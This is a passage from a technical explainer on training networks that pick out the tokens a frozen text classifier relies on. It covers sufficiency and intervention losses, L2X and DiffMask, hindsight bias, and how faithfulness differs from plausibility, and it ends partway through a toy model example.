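# Training explainers to select the tokens a fixed model relies on: sufficiency losses, intervention losses and the evidence for faithfulness

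## The fixed model, the explainer and what faithfulness means

A text classifier reads a passage and returns a probability for each of several labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of weights, and people can't learn why a classifier labeled a particular review positive by inspecting them. A common form of explanation picks out certain words in the review as the reason for the label. Researchers call the chosen words a rationale.

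An explainer is a second neural network that learns to choose rationales for the first, a classifier whose weights stay frozen throughout. Developers train the explainer with two kinds of loss. A sufficiency loss penalises it when the chosen words alone fail to reproduce the classifier's prediction. An intervention loss scores how the prediction changes when the developers deliberately change some of the words. Anyone can measure both by running the classifier. People want a rationale to consist of the words the classifier actually used, but this is harder to measure, and a low loss does not guarantee it.

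### One sentence and its mask

As an example, we use a classifier *f* as the fixed model and an invented review sentence *x*, "The first hour drags but Marlowe is superb", where Marlowe is an actor. We treat each of the eight words as one token, though real systems often split words into smaller pieces. We write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that *f* gives to class *c*, where *c* is the class that *f* predicts on the full sentence. In this invented example, *f* gives 0.92 to "positive" and 0.08 to "negative", so *c* is "positive".

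A mask is a vector with one entry per token, 1 for keep and 0 for remove. The mask (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) keeps only "superb". The kept tokens form the rationale *R*, and the removed tokens form the complement. Some methods use a soft mask, whose entries can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Since *f* still needs an input, every method also needs a replacement rule for the removed tokens. The rule can delete them or replace them with a mask symbol, a vector of zeros or a sampled word. Under the chosen rule, $x_R$ is the sentence with only the rationale kept, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the sentence with the rationale removed.

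### Searching for a rationale or training an explainer

The direct way to find a good mask is to search for it. Given one sentence, an optimiser adjusts the mask step by step, running *f* each time, until a small set of kept tokens preserves the prediction. For the next sentence it starts again from nothing. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) takes this route. If $L$ is the loss that says how bad a mask is, the search solves a fresh problem for every *x*:

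$$\min_m \; L(f, x, m)$$

Training an explainer $g_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, solves one problem for a whole collection of inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over } x \text{ of } L(f, x, g_\theta(x))$$

The explainer takes a sentence, and in some designs also the internal states of *f*, and outputs a mask. Training backpropagates the error through *f* to the explainer but updates only $\theta$. After training, producing a mask for a new sentence takes a single pass through $g_\theta$. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) object to searching for a mask for each image because of the computation it requires, and train a mask generator instead. However, the generated mask for a new input is a prediction, learned from other inputs, of what a search would have found.

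Formby and colleagues train their classifier together with the mask generator, so their problem differs from the one here. Older "select-then-predict" systems for text also train both parts together, with one network picking tokens and a second predicting from those tokens alone. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales marked by people, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) count such systems as faithful by construction, because the second network never receives the other tokens. A fixed model offers no such guarantee, because it received all eight words when it made its prediction, and the explainer has to work out afterwards which ones mattered. Freezing the model is still the right choice for understanding a classifier already in use, since retraining would change that classifier. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) also keeps its classifier frozen and trains a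 selector to pick image tiles for it.

### The rival methods

Trained explainers are an alternative to post-hoc attribution, an older family of methods that score every token using a fixed rule or a computation repeated for each input.

- Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts at a baseline input (for text, usually all-zero token vectors) and moves in a straight line to the real one, adding up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the two outputs.
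- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random subsets of words, records what *f* returns, and fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on versions close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score.
- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A token's score is its average contribution to the output when it joins different groups of the other tokens.
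- Attention weights are numbers that many language models compute anyway, to decide how much each token's representation contributes to the next layer. Using them as scores costs nothing extra.

Attention has drawn the most criticism as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights correlated little with gradient scores or with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), pointed out that this search had varied each weight independently of the parameters that compute it.

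The other three methods also disagree with each other, partly because each represents a missing token differently. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, LIME compares it with versions that lack some words, and SHAP depends on the replacement the user picks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A user who tries two methods can easily get two different explanations, and then needs a standard for choosing between them.

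### Faithful and plausible

The usual standard for an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates this from plausibility, the degree to which people find the explanation convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about cases like that of a judge who reads a risk score with an explanation and believes the explanation shows how the model produced the score. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

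Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning process" directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Recent definitions have moved towards properties that researchers can check. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it relative to a given model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. Among other things, the explanation must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. Under this definition, anyone who calls a rationale faithful has to specify the interventions and the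 tolerance, for example "with respect to deleting single words, up to an error of 0.05".

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and that some input will therefore always expose a mismatch. Instead of requiring strict faithfulness, they ask for measures of how faithful a method is, and where.

Comparing an explainer's rationales with human-marked ones, which several datasets supply, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The annotators cannot see how *f* works, and if they understood it well enough to mark its reasons, nobody would need an explainer. Their marks also show what supports the correct label, whereas an explainer has to account for wrong predictions too. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that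 highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides.

The clearest cases are shortcuts, where a classifier performs well by using a cue that has no real bearing on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A faithful rationale for this classifier has to include "Posting", but no annotator would mark the word as evidence of atheism, so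 an explainer that had learned to imitate human annotations would have hidden the fault.

Actors' names can do the same in film reviews. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used such names as shortcuts with a known effect on a sentiment classifier. They traced the effect to particular attention heads (small components of the network) that pushed the classifier towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Suppose that Marlowe's name appeared almost only in favourable reviews in the training data for the example's *f*. The faithful rationale may well be "Marlowe", even though a person asked why the sentence is positive would underline "superb".

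### Two standard scores

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for telling such rationales apart without asking a person, and both are still in wide use:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(x_R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when *f* sees only the rationale. Despite the name, a low value is the good one. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is gone, and there a high value is good. With invented probabilities for the Marlowe sentence, where $f_c(x)$ is 0.92:

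| Rationale | Probability, rationale only | Probability, rationale removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marlowe" | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| "superb" | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The name alone nearly restores the prediction, and when it is removed, *f* no longer classifies the sentence as positive. "Superb" does poorly on both tests, even though it looks like a sensible explanation.

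Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness falls below zero when *f* becomes more confident after losing the rationale, which is odd if the rationale was the reason for its prediction. Negative sufficiency is less surprising, because the words outside the rationale can count against the prediction. In an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), the human-marked words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher positive probability alone than the full review sentence does. Kamp and colleagues prefer to read sufficiency as the impact of the context, so zero means that the complement adds nothing and a high value means that it adds a lot. Across their tasks, the score was positive overall for BERT and negative for the newer ModernBERT, so a raw value means little without knowing which model produced it.

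Attribution methods score every token, so a comparison first has to turn the scores into a rationale by keeping the top *k* tokens. DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, so they use human annotation only to determine the length. They also average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

The scores take little compute but have known weaknesses. Computing them means running *f* on sentences with parts erased, which are unlike those it was trained on. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such erasure tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Language often violates this assumption, as in "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

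Even so, the scores are good enough to show that agreement with people is a poor guide to faithfulness. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues applied attention and LIME to the same classifier. Attention agreed better with the human marks (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored higher on both. *ICE* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI and measured the correlation, across individual examples, between overlap with human rationales and its own faithfulness score. The correlation was within 0.04 of zero for every model. About 400 examples per model is too few to rule out a weak correlation, but one that weak would not be useful for testing explainers.

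### What "causally sufficient" means

Papers on explanation sometimes call a rationale "causally sufficient", as Formby and colleagues do for regions of an image. The phrase comes from the theory of causation, and *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) distinguishes several versions of it. Facts are weakly sufficient for an outcome if bringing them about always produces the outcome, provided nobody interferes with anything else. They are directly sufficient if the outcome follows whatever values one forces on everything else. In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal the initial deposit plus 30% of income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000 and a loan, so this income and deposit are weakly sufficient for the loan. They are not directly sufficient, because an applicant who then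 spends 20,000 of the savings will not get the loan.

Beckers also proves that the versions coincide when no input causes another. Income and savings don't meet this condition, because income affects savings. The tokens fed to *f* do, because an experimenter can swap "superb" for "dull" without changing the other seven words. For a fixed model, a set of tokens is therefore causally sufficient if holding it in place guarantees the predicted class whatever tokens fill the other positions.

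That is much stronger than a low sufficiency score, which comes from a single replacement for the complement. "Marlowe" scored only 0.03, but *f* might still turn negative on "The first hour drags and Marlowe is dreadful". *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses an intermediate definition, in which a set of features is sufficient if the model's output, averaged over many replacements for the rest, stays within a chosen margin of the original.

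"Causal sufficiency" has an unrelated meaning in causal discovery, the field that infers cause-and-effect graphs from data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains it as the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables has been measured. If a hidden factor drives two variables, an algorithm that makes this assumption will wrongly connect them. The assumption is about a dataset, so no choice of tokens can satisfy or violate it. "Faithfulness" also has a different meaning in that field, where it means that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the causal graph implies.

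## The sufficiency loss: keeping the prediction with fewer tokens

A sufficiency loss trains the explainer using the same comparison as the ERASER sufficiency score. An explainer could get a perfect score by keeping every token, so developers must also limit the size of the rationale. L2X ("learning to explain") searches for the most informative set of a fixed number of tokens, while DiffMask ("differentiable masking") searches for the smallest rationale that keeps the change in the model's output within a set limit.

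### L2X: the most informative *k* tokens

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built L2X on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here one variable is the set of selected tokens, $X_S$, and the other is a label $Y$ drawn at random from *f*'s output probabilities. For the Marlowe sentence, $Y$ is "positive" 92% of the time. The correct label of the review plays no part. The user chooses a size *k*, and the explainer has to solve

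$$\max \; I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{with } |S| = k$$

Writing $P$ for the probabilities that *f* and the data jointly imply, the mutual information splits into two terms:

$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}[\log P(Y \mid X_S)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(Y)]$$

The first term is high when the selected tokens alone are enough to predict *f*'s output well. The second depends only on how often *f* gives each label overall, so the explainer cannot change it.

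Unfortunately, nobody can compute $P(Y \mid X_S)$. To find the probability of "positive" given only that the last word is "superb", one would have to average *f*'s output over every sentence that ends in "superb", weighted by how common each sentence is. Chen and colleagues instead train a second network, *q*, to guess *f*'s output from the selected tokens, with zero vectors in place of the rest. For any selection $x_S$, using *q* instead of the true probabilities lowers the score by a known quantity:

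$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P(Y \mid x_S)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log q(Y \mid x_S)] = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The score computed with *q* is therefore a lower bound on the true one. Suppose that *f* gives sentences ending in "superb" an average positive probability of 0.8, while *q* guesses 0.6. The true score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score with *q* is 0.8 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = −0.59. Training *q* to guess better closes the gap of 0.09, and training the explainer to select better tokens raises the bound. L2X does both at once by maximising

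$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_y f_y(x) \, \log q_y(x_S)$$

For a single sentence, this sum equals $-\mathrm{KL}(f(x) \,\|\, q(x_S))$ minus a term that depends only on $f(x)$. Maximising it therefore minimises the divergence between *f*'s output on the full sentence and *q*'s output on the rationale, so it is a sufficiency loss with *q* in place of *f*. If *q* matched the earlier invented probabilities for the Marlowe sentence, the divergence would be 0.005 for "Marlowe" (0.89 against 0.92) and 0.26 for "superb" (0.60 against 0.92).

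Mutual information is an average over all inputs, so a reader might worry that the explainer could do well overall while neglecting particular sentences. Chen and colleagues prove that the best explainer doesn't. For each *x*, it selects the tokens that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(Y \mid x_S)} \;\middle|\; x\right]$$

which is the expected length of a message that encodes *f*'s label for someone who has seen only $x_S$. The proof is short. A selection that is best for every sentence is also best on average, and an explainer that chose worse on any appreciable share of sentences would have a lower average. The result assumes an explainer flexible enough to make the best choice everywhere, which a real network may not be.

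L2X needs only *f*'s output probabilities on complete sentences, so it works on a classifier whose weights and gradients are unavailable. However, its loss is computed without running *f* on the rationale. Chen and colleagues ran that test after training, on film reviews averaging 231 words. A sentiment classifier given only the ten selected words assigned the same label as on the full review more than 90% of the time. Training *q* alongside the explainer also makes it possible for the positions of the kept tokens to encode the label. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that explainers and predictors trained together can reach a lower loss this way than with selections that don't encode it this way.

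One way to avoid this is to drop *q* and have the fixed classifier itself predict from the selected features, as DiffMask does. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) shows that L2X and several related methods all maximise a likelihood, and it distinguishes those that use the fixed classifier in this way from those that train a surrogate predictor.

### DiffMask: the fewest tokens within a margin

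De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, feed the masked sentence back into *f*. With $z$ for the mask, $\hat{x}$ for the masked sentence and $m$ for the margin, the explainer's problem is

$$\min_{\theta, b} \sum_x \|z(x)\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(f(x) \,\|\, f(\hat{x})) \le m \;\text{ for every } x$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in the mask, and $D$ is a divergence. De Cao and colleagues use KL in their experiments on BERT (a widely used language model from 2018). The replacement is a learned vector $b$, shared across all inputs, so $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$. They preferred this to a vector of zeros because nothing guarantees that *f* treats zeros as an absence of information.

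Gradient descent cannot handle the constraint directly, so they fold it into the loss with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \min_{\theta, b} \; \sum_x \|z(x)\|_0 + \lambda \left( D(f(x) \,\|\, f(\hat{x})) - m \right)$$

The multiplier works as an exchange rate between tokens and divergence. At $\lambda = 10$, keeping one more token costs 1, so it pays off only if it lowers the divergence by more than 0.1. One step of training on the Marlowe sentence, with an invented margin of 0.1, goes like this:

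1. *f* reads the full sentence. The training code stores the output and the hidden states, which are the vectors that *f* computes for each token at each layer.
2. The explainer reads the hidden states up to a chosen layer. It has a small classifier for each of those layers, and each classifier outputs a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for every token. Multiplying these gives the mask, so a single 0 at any layer is enough to drop the token.
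3. The code puts $b$ in place of every dropped token and runs *f* on the result. Suppose only "superb" remains and *f* now gives "positive" a probability of 0.60.
4. The divergence between the two outputs is 0.26, which exceeds the margin by 0.16.
5. The gradient passes back through *f* and adjusts the explainer and $b$ to lower the combined loss.
6. The multiplier moves in the opposite direction, by its learning rate times the excess. At a rate of 0.1, which De Cao and colleagues used, $\lambda$ rises by 0.016, and divergence becomes slightly more expensive at the next step. If the explainer had kept "Marlowe" instead, the divergence would have been 0.005 and $\lambda$ would have fallen by about 0.01.

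Neither a count of tokens nor a hard choice between 0 and 1 has a useful gradient, so the code samples each entry from a distribution that can produce exact zeros as well as values between 0 and 1. Training starts with the explainer keeping nearly every token, which the developers found essential for convergence.

The main argument for this loss is that it tests the explanation on *f* itself. When a mask entry is exactly zero, *f* receives no information about that token's identity. If the output stays the same, *f* can produce it without the token. An attention weight or a gradient doesn't show this, because a token with a low score may still affect the output.

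A larger margin makes the test weaker. De Cao and colleagues set it to 0.5 in the sentiment experiments and 1 for question answering. On the Marlowe sentence, a margin of 0.5 would let the probability of "positive" fall from 0.92 to about 0.45, so the rationale could pass even though *f* now predicted the other class. The original problem imposes the margin on every input, but a single multiplier for the whole dataset only controls the total, so some sentences can exceed the margin as long as others stay well below it.

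### Fixed size, size penalty or constraint

A fixed size like L2X's is the easiest to work with, and it makes rationales from different methods directly comparable. But the right number of words varies with the input. A one-line rave may need only one word, while a long review that praises the cast and criticizes the script may need twenty. A rationale cannot preserve the prediction if *k* is too small, and the explainer has to fill it with words that *f* barely used if *k* is too large.

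A size penalty lets the number of kept tokens vary. The developer multiplies that number by a fixed coefficient and adds the result to the loss. Senetaire and colleagues remark that the best coefficient is hard to find in practice, and Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why. The coefficient sets how much weight one quantity gets relative to another, and the developer learns what level it leads to only by training the model. In one of their examples, a network had to have at least half of its weights at zero, and a systematic search took seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and none of 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude met the target. A multiplier that was updated during training, as DiffMask's is, met it for 15 of 20 step sizes on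 the same grid. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked.

Sometimes no fixed coefficient selects the shortest acceptable rationale. Suppose that for some sentence the best one-token rationale has a divergence of 0.30, the best two-token rationale 0.25 and the best three-token rationale 0.02. If the developer will accept a divergence of up to 0.25, the answer should be two tokens. But if the loss is the number of tokens plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, two tokens beat one only when $\lambda$ is above 20, and they beat three only when $\lambda$ is below about 4.3. Every coefficient therefore leads to one token or three. Adjusting the multiplier during training doesn't fully solve this, because the selection can alternate between one token and three. Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain method, which DiffMask uses, failed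 to converge on a problem of this shape, and they had to damp the updates to the multiplier.

They also recommend keeping constraints for real requirements and using penalties for preferences. DiffMask fits this advice because it constrains the change in the prediction, which a sufficient rationale must preserve, and penalizes length, since brevity is merely desirable. The constraint applies only to training data, so a rationale for a new sentence may exceed the margin. Users can check this by running *f* once on the rationale.

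*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem without choosing a size. It scores how much each internal component of a frozen language model matters for a task, with no size penalty. At each training step, it draws a random budget *k* and shifts all the scores by the same amount so that the soft mask adds up to *k*. One run produces a ranking that works at every size, whereas the mask-learning methods it was compared with had to train a new mask for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation. The method learns one set of scores per task rather than an explainer that reads each input, but the budget sampling does not depend on this.

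Counting tokens is also only one way to measure the size of a selection. *SMILE* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, argues that developers should limit both the number of selected features and how much information those features carry about the input. In its toy example, two pairs of features predict the label about equally well, so neither the count nor the prediction distinguishes them. In the Marlowe sentence, "Marlowe" and "superb" each count as one token, though a rare name may reveal far more about the rest of the review than a common adjective does.

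### Hindsight bias

The main objection to sufficiency losses is that *f* may have used a token even if it could make the same prediction without it. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Someone who already knows the prediction can look for a smaller input that happens to produce it, but *f* had to compute the prediction from the whole input.

They demonstrate the problem with a counting task. A small network reads a sequence of up to ten digits and two query digits, such as 8 and 1, and has to decide whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The network gets over 99% of test cases right, so it must be counting both. Exact search, which finds the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer, keeps a single 8. One 8 and no 1s is still "more 8s than 1s", so the sufficiency loss is essentially zero. But a single 8 is a wrong account of how the network reached its answer, because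 it leaves out the other 8s and all the 1s.

The same problem occurs with real text. In one example from De Cao and colleagues, a passage describes where two American football teams practised and stayed, and the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Exact search keeps almost nothing but the answer and drops the question. A model given only the answer has little else to return, so its prediction hardly shows that it ignored the question when it had the whole passage.

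The problem is partly that the loss tries only one replacement for the missing tokens. The single 8 is not causally sufficient in the strict sense, since filling the other positions with 1s would change the answer. A stricter test would help, but it would not remove the bias, because the tokens that guarantee an output need not include every token the model used to compute it. In the sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, the three 8s guarantee a "yes" whatever digits fill the other two positions, because two 1s cannot outnumber them. No set that lacks one of the 8s can guarantee it. Even the strictest test would therefore select the three 8s and leave out the 1, which the network also had to count.

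DiffMask addresses this problem by training one explainer on many inputs and letting it read *f*'s hidden states only up to a given layer, so it cannot see what *f* computes later. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, use the same approach for models that operate on graphs, and rely on both the shared explainer and its restricted access to prevent hindsight bias.

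In the counting network, for example, the first layer combines each digit with the query but not with the other digits, and the second layer does the counting. The first layer's output therefore shows an explainer whether a digit is an 8 and whether the query asks about 8s, but not how many other 8s there are. The explainer's input is the same for every 8, so it can't single one out, and dropping them all would change many answers. The same is true of the 1s. The best it can do is keep every 8 and every 1 and drop the rest, and De Cao and colleagues found that it did. When they let the explainer read only the embeddings, which contain the digits before the network has combined them with the query, it gave every digit equal weight.

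They measured this against a known answer. Because the first layer cannot count, all the counting has to happen in the second, and a plot of the first layer's output showed a clean separation between digits in the query and other digits. The correct attribution therefore spreads evenly over the hidden states for the two queried digits. They compared each method's attributions with this answer using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for ones that do not overlap:

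| Method | Divergence from the known answer |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure search | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues (2019), noise added to the states | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues (2020), noise that limits information | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

These figures are for attribution to the first layer's hidden states, not to the input digits. For the digits, De Cao and colleagues show examples and report that the pattern held across the test set. The perfect score also comes from one small network, on a task designed to expose the fault that DiffMask was built to fix.

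Schlichtkrull and colleagues provide a more direct test of the remedy. In their version, the network receives a graph with 6 to 12 coloured edges and determines whether one colour outnumbers another, so a faithful explanation keeps every edge of both colours. They ran their method in two forms, one with a trained explainer and one that optimised the mask separately for each graph. The scores below combine precision and recall, with 100 as a perfect match:

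| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| Their method, optimised per graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| Their method, trained explainer | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

With the same loss, the trained explainer found all the relevant edges, and the separate optimisation found about a quarter of them. This is a good reason to train an explainer even when computation is plentiful. However, the separate optimisation lacks both the shared training and the restriction on what the explainer can read, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Integrated gradients came much closer here than in De Cao's table, which suggests that its relative performance depends on the task and the measure.

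The remedy works because the explainer lacks the information to take the shortcut, but withholding that information is harder in a large model. In BERT, each token's hidden state contains information from the whole sentence after a few layers, and the top layers contain the answer. An explainer that reads those layers could, in principle, learn to keep whatever reproduces the answer. L2X lacks this protection too, since its explainer reads the whole input and could do the counting itself if it were large enough.

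Schlichtkrull and colleagues found evidence that the remedy helps on a real task. They applied their method to a three-layer graph network that answers questions from several documents. The trained explainer kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Without a trained explainer, the method placed only 0.4% of its edges in the bottom layer and 91% in the top one. Removing the whole bottom layer from the network lowered accuracy by 26 points, while removing the top one lowered it by 7. This fits the trained explainer's selection much better than the selection made without one.

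### What DiffMask found in BERT

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The explainer removed 46% of the input tokens, and the model's F1 score went from 37.9% to 38.3%. When it masked hidden states instead, it removed 68% of them and the score was 38.9%. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the attributions varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for tokens and 0.03 for hidden states. Because F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, a masked model could match the original's score while disagreeing with it on many sentences. The F1 scores are therefore weaker evidence of sufficiency than a direct comparison of the two outputs.

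The explainer dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation, and kept adjectives and nouns. As it read higher layers, it kept strongly positive and negative words for longer than neutral ones. These choices make the rationales plausible. The marker that BERT adds to the start of every input allows a check of faithfulness that doesn't depend on human judgement. The classifier reads its answer from the marker's final hidden state, so this state must matter. DiffMask gave it the highest attribution in 99% of validation sentences, compared with 71% for Schulz and colleagues' method. The explainer could still drop the marker as an input token, because BERT can reconstruct it.

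They also tried optimising the masks for each sentence separately, and the method removed every hidden state at every layer. Because the replacement vector $b$ was trained on only one sentence, it had learned to produce the right output by itself. In this extreme case, the sufficiency loss was low even though the rationale was empty and explained nothing.

For question answering they used a 24-layer BERT model. In the Broncos example, the explainer kept "Santa Clara Marriott", a hotel and a wrong answer, until it could read layers 13 to 16. They interpret this to mean that the model needs that many layers to rule the hotel out. Across the dataset, an explainer reading the higher layers could mask more than 95% of tokens while the model kept its original answer over 90% of the time. The explainer kept punctuation until after layer 17, probably because it marks where sentences end, whereas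 the sentiment model could do without it. When the model answered wrongly, the explainer still kept the correct answer about 60% of the time, perhaps because it was still a candidate.

No one knows the right rationale for these BERT predictions. De Cao and colleagues compared DiffMask with other methods on a few examples and argued that its rationales made more sense. A rationale that includes the question is more plausible than one that leaves it out, but that doesn't show that BERT relied on the question.

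### The method in 2026

*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still uses the basic design to train an explainer for a frozen image classifier. One part of the loss preserves information about the prediction, and another limits how much of the image the explainer keeps. The explainer takes as input the features from which the classifier's final layers compute the class, so it has access to almost everything that determines the prediction. By De Cao and colleagues' reasoning, this makes it vulnerable to hindsight bias.

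For large language models, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, adapted DiffMask to find out whether a user's question is ambiguous. They look for the words that most affect the model's uncertainty, replace them with synonyms, and check whether the answers start to disagree. If $r_i$ is how strongly the method masks token *i*, from 0 to 1, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token (a measure of its uncertainty), the adapted method solves

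$$\max_r \; \left| H(f(x_r)) - H(f(x)) \right| - \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

The adapted version reverses the original objective. DiffMask removes as many tokens as it can without changing the output, while the adapted version looks for the few tokens whose removal changes the entropy most. It also drops two features that De Cao and colleagues considered essential. It optimises a new mask for each question, in 30 steps, instead of training an explainer, and it fixes the coefficient of the size penalty at 0.5. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared it with two ways of choosing the words that need less computation, one based on gradients and the other on decoding the model's intermediate states. All three detected ambiguity about equally well, within roughly 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the gradient method was slightly more stable. They concluded that the signal comes mainly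 from changing the words, whichever method chooses them.

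## The intervention loss: changing chosen tokens and scoring the response

As the counting task showed, a rationale can leave out tokens that *f* used and still reproduce the prediction when everything else is blanked out. To compute an intervention loss, developers can instead rewrite the words outside the rationale, remove the rationale, or edit the sentence slightly and check that the explainer still picks the same words. These changes expose different faults, so a rationale can do well under one and badly under another.

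### Invariance, necessity and stability terms

Write $x^{C \leftarrow u}$ for the sentence with other words *u* in place of the complement, and $x^{R \leftarrow u}$ for the sentence with other words in place of the rationale. As before, $D$ is a divergence between two outputs. The invariance term is the average divergence when the complement changes and the rationale stays:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}_u \, D\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x^{C \leftarrow u})\big)$$

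If the only replacement is a blank, the intervention loss is the same as the sufficiency loss. Adding more replacements makes it stricter. In the Marlowe sentence, keeping only the name gave a divergence of only 0.005. But suppose *f* gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 on "The first hour drags and Marlowe is dreadful". The divergence for that replacement is 0.86, so "Marlowe" no longer looks like a complete rationale.

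The necessity term rewards change when the rationale goes:

$$L_{\text{nec}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_u \, D\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x^{R \leftarrow u})\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, a large change gives a low loss. With the earlier probabilities, removing "Marlowe" gives a loss of −0.58, and removing "superb" gives −0.01.

Like the sufficiency loss, both terms need a limit on the size of the rationale. Otherwise an explainer could usually do well on both by keeping the whole sentence.

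The stability term compares the explainer's masks for a sentence and for a lightly edited copy $x'$:

$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \, \frac{\|g_\theta(x) - g_\theta(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) measures stability with this ratio. The ratio does not depend on *f*, so an explainer that always keeps the first three words gets a perfect score. Developers therefore need to pair it with a term that runs *f*. All three terms also have versions that change *f*'s hidden states instead of its input tokens.

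### A model small enough to check

Take a model with three tokens, "good", "not" and "dull", each present (1) or absent (0). Its score is

$$s = 2\,\text{good} - 4\,\text{good}\cdot\text{not} - \text{dull}$$

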